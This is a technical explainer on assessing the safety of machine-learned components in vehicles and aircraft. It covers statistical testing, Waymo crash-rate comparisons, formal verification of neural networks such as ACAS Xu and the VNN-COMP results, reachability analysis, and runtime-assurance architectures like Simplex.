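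Ordinary simulation also wastes most of its time, because nothing happens in most miles. Importance sampling concentrates on the dangerous ones and corrects for the bias afterwards. Suppose a car crashes only when another driver cuts in sharply, which happens once in 100,000 miles, and it fails to avoid one such driver in 1,000. The true rate is one crash per 100 million miles. Engineers can instead simulate a sharp cut-in every mile. They then see a crash about every 1,000 miles and count each one as 1/100,000 of a crash:

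1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 100 million

Testing an automated car against simulated drivers trained to challenge it can give the same estimate of its failure rate in far fewer miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this method sped up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. The top of that range is close to the best that researchers have reported.

The figure of one cut-in per 100,000 miles came from outside the simulation, so running more simulations cannot correct it. If drivers actually cut in twice as often, the real crash rate is twice the estimate. The method also assigns no risk to anything the engineers left out of the simulator. If the car also fails to detect overturned lorries, and the simulator contains none, the estimate stays at one in 100 million however long the simulator runs.

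### Testing by scenario

Scenario-based testing starts from a catalogue of traffic situations. Engineers describe a scenario in words, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road ahead of a car. They then set a range for each quantity, perhaps 10 to 40 metres for the pedestrian's distance and 20 to 60 km/h for the car's speed, and choose exact values for each test. With four such quantities and ten values for each, testing every combination takes 10,000 tests for this one scenario.

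Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free software package for driverless cars, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The software had 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations.

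Testing can show quickly that a system is bad. A few thousand miles were enough in principle to show that this system was unfit for public roads, but no similar effort could show that another system was fit. Passing a catalogue of test situations is good evidence only if the catalogue contains the situations that will cause failures, in the variants that will cause them. Construction zones would be an obvious entry in any catalogue, yet Waymo's cars still drove into a closed one on Highway 101.

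To turn test results into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road. A car that passes 98% of its scenarios might fail once a week or once a century, depending on how often it encounters the other 2%.

### What the crash records show

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so operating experience can support conclusions about crash rates sooner. In the cities where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles away from freeways. At that rate, they would have about 200 crashes in 50 million miles, which is plenty for a comparison.

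The main peer-reviewed study of crash types is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study's main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a newer comparison from outside the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, supported the work, which was submitted to a journal in July. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes, while people report far less. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of human crashes go unreported.

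Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government. They removed those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not really crashes, and then read the descriptions of the remaining 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The rates in the table are per million miles and exclude freeways.

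| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
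| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, and the smallest reduction within the interval is 60%. The intervals for pedestrians and cyclists are wide enough to include both a large improvement and a deterioration. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, are much clearer for both groups. They show 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 cyclist crashes where they would have had 65.

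### How far to trust the comparison

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the descriptions come from the companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that a language model reading the same kind of report recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which separate point-of-contact data showed that the automated car had struck someone or something. The model missed the others because it tended to follow the operator's account. Human readers may do better, but they were reading descriptions written by the same operators.

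Empty cars also distort the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the study, 31 were empty. In Jang's data, which cover several companies, empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. They do not explain why there were fewer crashes. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which do not depend on whether the car was occupied, fell by 82%, as did injury crashes.

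Estimates of the human crash rate vary widely with the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across the wider urban area, including Oakland, who had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, about five times as high, because it gives more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most and adds an estimate for unreported injuries. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes as causing injury. Across all cities, it reports rates of 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.18, close to Teoh and colleagues' 0.19. The agreement is reassuring, although both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

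Neither analysis fully adjusts for the time of day. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may do more of their driving at dangerous hours, which would make the comparison unfair to Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since combined crash records with hourly traffic data to build human benchmarks by time of day and day of the week. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) announced that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted two studies on time and location.

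All these results concern one company, and its competitors do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Jang compares the mix of crashes, which does not require mileage, and finds that single-vehicle crashes and crashes during turns across another vehicle's path make up a smaller share for automated cars than for human drivers. Automated cars could still have more crashes in total, so the smaller share is little evidence of safety by itself. Analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

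### Is there enough evidence about deaths?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The result is therefore compatible with robotaxis being no better than human drivers at avoiding fatal crashes.

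At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Having none would be strong evidence of a lower rate, but Waymo's fleet has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but these comparisons count every crash in which a vehicle is involved.

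With six fatal crashes expected, one would still be a statistically significant improvement, because human drivers would have one or none only 1.7% of the time. Two would not be significant, because human drivers would have two or fewer 6.2% of the time. The conclusion could therefore depend on a single crash, or on the choice of benchmark. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) quotes Waymo's finding that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. If we should expect four fatal crashes on Waymo's streets instead of six, even one would be too many for a significant result. Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles, and it does not report deaths separately.

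The strongest related figure combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's cars were in about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for the human benchmark. It would be surprising if deaths had not fallen as well. But the size of the fall depends on whether serious robotaxi crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human-driven cars, and three crashes are too few to tell.

### One average or many estimates

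A single failure rate is an average over the conditions in which it was measured. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a method that estimates the rate separately for each situation, such as rain at night. The data can come from running the component in shadow mode, as with the hotel's valve controller.

They tried it on a network that finds people in photographs taken from cars. Over the whole test set, it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a success rate of 65%. Many of the missed people may be distant or half hidden, so the network would not necessarily miss a third of the pedestrians directly ahead. The results look different when split by situation, even though a pooled estimate from more than 24,000 cases looks very precise.

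| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Each estimate starts with one assumed success and one assumed failure. For r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and the uncertainty score is 2/(r + s + 2). In fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated success rate is 6/24, or 0.25. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The observed success rate there is zero, but CUBICS gives an estimate of 1/3 with an uncertainty of 2/3, which indicates that more data is needed.

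Herd and colleagues then weight each situation by how often it occurs and combine the estimates. The average is again 65%, but the uncertainty is about 21 times as large as in the pooled version, because thousands of sunny images no longer count as evidence about fog.

The separate estimates are most useful when conditions change. Only about 0.1% of the people in the test set appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so those conditions hardly affect the average. If a carmaker used the network in a city where that share was 10%, the expected success rate would drop from 65% to about 61%. An engineer couldn't calculate this from the pooled figure alone. With the separate estimates, the engineer could also decide to keep the car out of fog, or collect more foggy images first.

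When the car's weather estimate is uncertain, CUBICS splits each result between the possible conditions. If the estimate is an 80% chance of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. A few wrong labels were enough to cause this because there were so few real fog cases.

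Splitting the data also makes each sample smaller. The runway network's operational domain had 390,625 combinations of conditions. Showing an error rate below 0.1% in every combination would take 3,000 independent images of each with no errors, or about 1.2 billion images in total. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations to keep the number manageable, which assumes that the network behaves similarly within each group. The method also treats every miss as equally serious, whether the person is in front of the bumper or 100 metres away, and gives old results the same weight as new ones. It provides no estimate for situations that nobody thought to list.

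## Can a neural network be proved safe before it is used?

However many inputs engineers test, a network may still fail on one they did not try. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a component has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Its best-known application is to ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

### ACAS Xu

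The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 prototype neural networks could do the same job in less than 3 MB.

Here a learned component replaces an engineered one, as in Collins's cruising-altitude network. The table gives the intended advice for every situation it contains, but the network has to generate the advice for situations in between, and that advice could be wrong.

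Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, its speed and the drone's own speed. Two other quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. A network contains 300 neurons in six layers and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3.

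In earlier certification work, the system was tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had passed all of them, by the zero-failure rule its failure rate could still have been as high as two per million encounters.

One property that engineers would like to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Let X be the set of such encounters, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each of the five inputs. The property is then:

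for every x in X, y(clear) > min(y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right))

A verifier searches X for a counterexample to this rule, an encounter in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score or ties for it. If it finds one, the engineers can examine that encounter. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the rule holds throughout X.

### How Reluplex searches

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. If engineers knew the state of every neuron, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of active and inactive states.

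Reluplex, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, puts off choosing between the states for as long as possible. The two-neuron network that calculated an aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline shows how:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Reluplex checks whether any x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0, then corrects values that violate a constraint.

1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
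2. The neurons' outputs must add up to y, so it sets the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so it raises the input to 0.5.
4. The first neuron's input is x, so x must be 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0.

All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without having to assume that either neuron is active or inactive. On harder problems, fixing one violated constraint can break another. When Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough to solve the problem.

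Two versions of the "directly ahead" property were each proved for 42 networks. Proving another property for 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and the search timed out on the other four.

Some properties turned out to be false. For instance, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached a result. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the developers decided that this was acceptable. A counterexample therefore shows only that the network violates the property, and people still have to decide which one to change.

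### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

The fastest verifiers now use a different method, bound propagation. The verifier starts with limits on the inputs and works out limits on each layer's values in turn until it reaches the output.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5 in the two-neuron network when x is between −1 and 1. The first neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron. Adding the two gives

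0 ≤ y ≤ 2

This doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because the limit of 2 is too pessimistic. To reach it, both neurons would have to output 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem and calculating the limits again for each part. Here the verifier splits at x = 0:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so y ≤ 1.
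- If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 1.

The two cases together cover every x, so y is never more than 1 and the property holds. In a larger problem, the verifier keeps splitting only the parts whose limits do not yet prove the property.

Better limits reduce the number of splits. Instead of a single number for each neuron, a verifier can keep a straight line that the neuron's output never rises above. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the lines, x cancels out:

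y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the property without a split. Larger networks usually need splits as well, because the lines fit less closely with each layer. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best tools combine line-based limits with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, which can work on many parts at once.

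### Why no known method is always fast

Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Finding a counterexample is in NP because checking one only requires running the network. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be rewritten as this one, so a method that always verified networks quickly could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

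The logic problem 3-SAT shows how the rewriting works. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check that clause:

ReLU(c − a − b)

It outputs 1 when c is 1 and the others are 0, the only combination that makes the clause false, and outputs 0 for the other seven combinations. A network with one such neuron per clause can add up their outputs, and the total can reach 0 only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, which more neurons can check, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at those two values when x lies between them. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

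On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a machine-checked proof came with it. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither result affects NP-completeness, which concerns how problems translate into each other. P versus NP, the question of whether any algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time (the usual meaning of "fast" in this theory), remains open. Rewriting a network as a 3-SAT problem can also make it much larger, which could cancel the gain from a faster algorithm.

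NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the competition. Its regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. About a third of the instances came from one set of very small networks that classify sentences. Without that set, α,β-CROWN would have solved 91%.

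The table gives the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Power flow on an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
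| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Verifying properties of the ACAS Xu networks once took hours or days. The time limit is now 116 seconds per instance, and three tools solved all 186 instances within it.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winner solved every instance for a network with 138 million parameters, but just over 60% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some instances for the large network allowed only a single pixel to change, and transformers use operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between straight lines.

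The overall share of 94% does not estimate the chance of proving a property of a new network, because the instances were not chosen to represent new networks. The entrants voted on which sets to include. Some of the sets' organisers removed the easiest instances, and others deliberately added counterexamples to catch faulty tools.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can itself have bugs. In the regular track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. An unfinished tool had 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

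An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but the engineer can detect it by running the network on that input. A false proof can do more harm because it could put a dangerous network into service, and there is no equally simple way to detect it.

Developers therefore test verifiers on problems with known answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set in which every instance had a hidden counterexample, so any tool that reported a proof probably had a bug. The 2026 version mixed true and false properties. The winner, whose developers also proposed the set, found 45 counterexamples, while PyRAT, which came third, found 7. An ordinary search can easily miss a counterexample, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

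For most other problems, nobody knows the answer in advance, so the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it gave incorrect answers on two other sets, and nobody has shown independently that the remaining 77 proofs are sound.

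Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, created it in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. AI can evidently help to write a strong verifier quickly, which makes it more important to check the answers without trusting the code. Some researchers are working on verifiers that write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs in the long term.

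### Proofs about the whole control loop

Each action a neural-network controller takes changes its next input, so a proof about one output does not show that the vehicle is safe. Reachability analysis covers the whole control loop. It starts with a range of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bounds the commands the network could give in any of them. A physical model then gives the range of states that could follow. The analysis repeats this for every control step and checks that no range includes an unsafe state.

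Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition in which four tools tried to solve 12 such problems. One is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Its car starts at about 30 metres a second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car that begins to brake. At speed v the car must keep a distance of at least

D = 10 + 1.4v

or 52 metres at the start. The controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds, so covering the required five seconds takes 50 steps. All four tools proved that the car keeps its distance, each in less than four seconds of computing.

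That proof relies on a simple model of the car, in which the acceleration a follows the command c after a short delay, with a small term for air resistance:

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The proof also assumes that the controller receives the exact distance and speeds, and that the car in front brakes at only about 2 metres per second squared. The car in the pedestrian example braked more than three times as hard when it stopped from 50 km/h in 14 metres. The proof therefore doesn't cover an emergency stop by the car in front, and it doesn't cover anything after five seconds.

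Changing an assumption can reverse the result of verification. In a problem based on the ACAS family, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend as another aircraft approaches. With the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet a second, two tools proved that the requirement was met if the pilot always responds with the middle allowed acceleration. Both tools found violations if the pilot responds with the worst allowed acceleration.

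In another problem, a network balances a pendulum. Three tools proved that the pendulum meets its target when commands change every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, treated commands as changing continuously and found a starting point from which the pendulum misses its target.

The requirement can also be wrong. In the aircraft problem, a network violates the requirement if the two altitudes come within 100 feet of each other during the first ten seconds. But the aircraft are then still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so a violation need not be a near-collision. At the fastest initial descent, 28.5 feet a second, even an immediate climb at the highest acceleration in the model can leave the altitudes about 93 feet apart after two seconds, and in such cases no network could meet the requirement.

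### Why longer proofs are harder

Errors in the bounds build up from one step to the next. Suppose a controller moves a machine towards zero by subtracting half its position x at each step. If x starts between 1 and 2, it will be between 0.5 and 1 after one step. A tool that treats the position and the command as independent subtracts any value between 0.5 and 1 from any position between 1 and 2, and gets a range from 0 to 1.5. After two steps the true range has narrowed to between 0.25 and 0.5, but the tool's range has widened to between −0.75 and 1.5.

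The tools in the competition track how quantities depend on each other, which slows this growth but does not always stop it. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem as posed, though its controller has only two layers of 256 neurons and behaved well in simulations. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of initial speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the safety rule, whose speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance.

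The controller that updates most often in the set balances a pole on a moving cart, issuing a new command every 0.02 seconds. Proving its property takes 500 steps, and only one tool succeeded, after first reducing each starting range to 40% of its original size.

None of the controllers in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons, and the results have hardly changed since 2025. Closed-loop proof is therefore practical for small controllers over short periods, but far from practical for a network that drives a car from camera images.

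### Nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula

For ACAS Xu, engineers could define "directly ahead" with limits on angles and distances, but no such limits on pixel values define a pedestrian.

Researchers usually prove something more modest, called local robustness. They take an image a that the network classifies correctly and show that small changes do not alter the result:

if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, the network gives x the same label as a

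The vision transformers in the competition had to meet this condition with ε = 1/255, or one step of brightness, which is a tiny change for a street scene. When a pedestrian in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a white wall, some pixels can change by more than 100 steps. Each proof also applies only to images very close to one particular photograph, and a car's next image will almost certainly not be that close to any of the photographs used.

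Another set in the competition uses a more realistic change, a slight movement of the camera. The winner proved 93 of the set's 100 instances, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Robustness checks are more useful when they find a counterexample. The traffic-sign networks classify German signs with 82% to 96% accuracy. With brightness changes of 1 to 15 steps, the winning tool found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness in any instance. Small disturbances can therefore make these networks misclassify signs, even though their test scores look good.

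A second network can partly solve the specification problem by generating the images. One set of problems in the competition concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The set's developers joined the controller to an image generator with four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then check the controller on every image the generator could produce for a range of positions. The winner solved all 60 instances. But the proof does not cover wet taxiways if the generator never draws one.

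### Proofs in exact arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the available numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two computers can therefore get different outputs from the same weights if they add in a different order.

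A property proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network's calculations are rounded. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does.

Rounding can also introduce errors into the verifier's own calculations. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact ones would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the answer but do not guarantee that it is correct.

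Rounding can determine whether a counterexample breaks the rule. The 2026 competition therefore gave a tool full credit if its counterexample came within 0.0001 of breaking the rule, but did not let such a near miss overturn another tool's proof. This scoring is fair to the entrants, but it leaves open whether a network so close to the limit is safe.

Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a result with a margin. If rounding can change any score by at most 0.001, a proof that "clear of conflict" loses by at least 0.01 still holds on the aircraft's computer. This requires a reliable limit on the rounding error. PyRAT's developers say its analysis accounts for rounding when PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for robustness proofs.

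Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised model of the network. General software verifiers can do this in principle, but they scale poorly to large networks, and earlier studies found that they gave many wrong answers in some settings.

Storing the weights in 8 bits for flight hardware can change a network far more than 32-bit rounding does. A proof about the original network therefore gives little assurance about the converted one unless engineers also prove a limit on how much their outputs can differ. Agogino and colleagues include formal methods among the evidence for certification and ask for separate evidence about the trained model and its executable version.

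### Networks designed to be proved

Developers can train a network in a way that makes its safety easier to prove. In certified training, they calculate limits on the network's output for a whole region around each training example, then adjust the weights to improve the worst case in that region. Training on the examples alone does not protect against the worst case.

On a widely used set of small photographs, networks tested for provable robustness were less accurate than ordinary networks, which classify more than 95% of the images correctly. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its answer was both correct and robust to changes of 2 brightness steps for 66% of them. A network trained for changes of 8 steps classified only 57% of the images correctly, with proofs for 35%. A carmaker would give up a lot of everyday accuracy for protection against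 very small changes.

Small controllers benefit more from training that makes verification easier. In the closed-loop competition, two networks of the same size steered a robot around an obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole ranges of states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

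Some proofs about small controllers cover unlimited operating time. They use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, similar to stored energy. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its target, the system must settle there. Two tools solved all 80 instances of this kind for a simulated drone, proving 68 and finding violations in the other 12. The drone's motion was modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

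Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating proof on parts of a system whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. A contract at each interface would state what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For example, the cruise controller's contract might assume that the measured distance to the car ahead is within 1 metre of the true distance. Engineers could then include every error up to 1 metre in the reachability analysis. This approach also suits simple fallback controllers, which have few inputs and a narrow task.

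The perception network still has to meet its part of the contract, and the evidence that it does usually comes from tests. If its distance estimate is within 1 metre of the true value in 99.9% of frames, at ten frames a second it will still break the assumption about 36 times an hour, and the proof doesn't cover what the car does in those frames.

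## Can a simpler system prevent harm when the learned component fails?

Testing cannot show that a large network fails rarely enough for the most critical functions, and nobody can yet prove that a network driving from camera images is safe. Engineers can instead assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and build the rest of the system to catch its mistakes. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor can override the learned component and hand control to a simpler fallback. Google's cooling system uses a mild form of runtime assurance, automatically leaving AI control when it violates a constraint.

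### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows a pattern called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle. A Simplex system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor predicts the car's position and speed at the next check if it follows that command.
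3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback controller, which here only brakes, could still stop the car in time from that position and speed.
4. If it could, a switch sends the learned controller's command to the car. Otherwise the switch sends the fallback's command.

The safety argument is by induction. The car starts in a state from which the fallback can stop it, and every command that passes the check leads to another such state. When a command fails the check, the fallback takes over while it can still stop the car.

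Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this argument does not depend on how the learned controller works. Developers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof, whereas strictly speaking they would have to restart a record of failure-free miles from zero. The paper adds that developers still need some confidence in the learned controller itself, even with a monitor.

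### The recoverable set

The monitor has to keep the system inside the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Waiting until the system breaks a safety limit would be too late. For example, if a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour, it hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For a car that brakes at a metres per second squared after a delay of t seconds, a state with speed v and distance d to the obstacle is recoverable if

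d ≥ vt + v²/2a

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 6 metres before the brakes engage and 33.3 metres while braking. It needs 39.3 metres to stop.

The monitor has to act slightly before that point. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 41 metres the car can still stop in time, but if it holds its speed it will be 39 metres away at the next check, which is too close, so the monitor must start braking at 41 metres.

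Now suppose the monitor's own sensor detects obstacles only within 35 metres. At 20 m/s the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even with a perfect monitor and perfect brakes. The remedy is to drive more slowly. Solving

0.3v + v²/12 = 35

gives a top speed of about 18.8 m/s (68 km/h), or slightly less to allow for the time between checks. The range of the monitor's sensor therefore limits the car's speed, however far ahead the learned component can detect things.

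The calculation also assumes a dry road. If the surface allows braking of only 3 m/s², the car needs 72.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor designed for 6 m/s² would start braking too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Designers can always assume the worst surface, but the car then needs nearly twice as much clear road ahead even when the road is dry.

An aircraft has many more variables, so no short formula describes its recoverable set. Its monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that the path stays within the limits and ends in a state already known to be safe. Measurement errors affect the simulation more the further ahead it runs. The fallback can even be unverified, such as a second neural network that plans escape routes, because the monitor checks each plan. If the network fails to produce a new plan that passes,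 the vehicle follows the last one that did.

### Gentler ways to intervene

Basic Simplex either lets the learned controller act freely or replaces it completely, while a shield restricts which actions the controller can take. For example, if a learned component chooses between staying in its lane, moving left and moving right, a shield can block "move left" whenever a vehicle is alongside on the left.

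Steering angles and accelerations are continuous, so a designer cannot list every forbidden value. A filter can instead replace the proposed command with the nearest allowed one. If u is the command sent to the car, the filter solves

minimise (u − u_learned)², with u restricted to allowed commands

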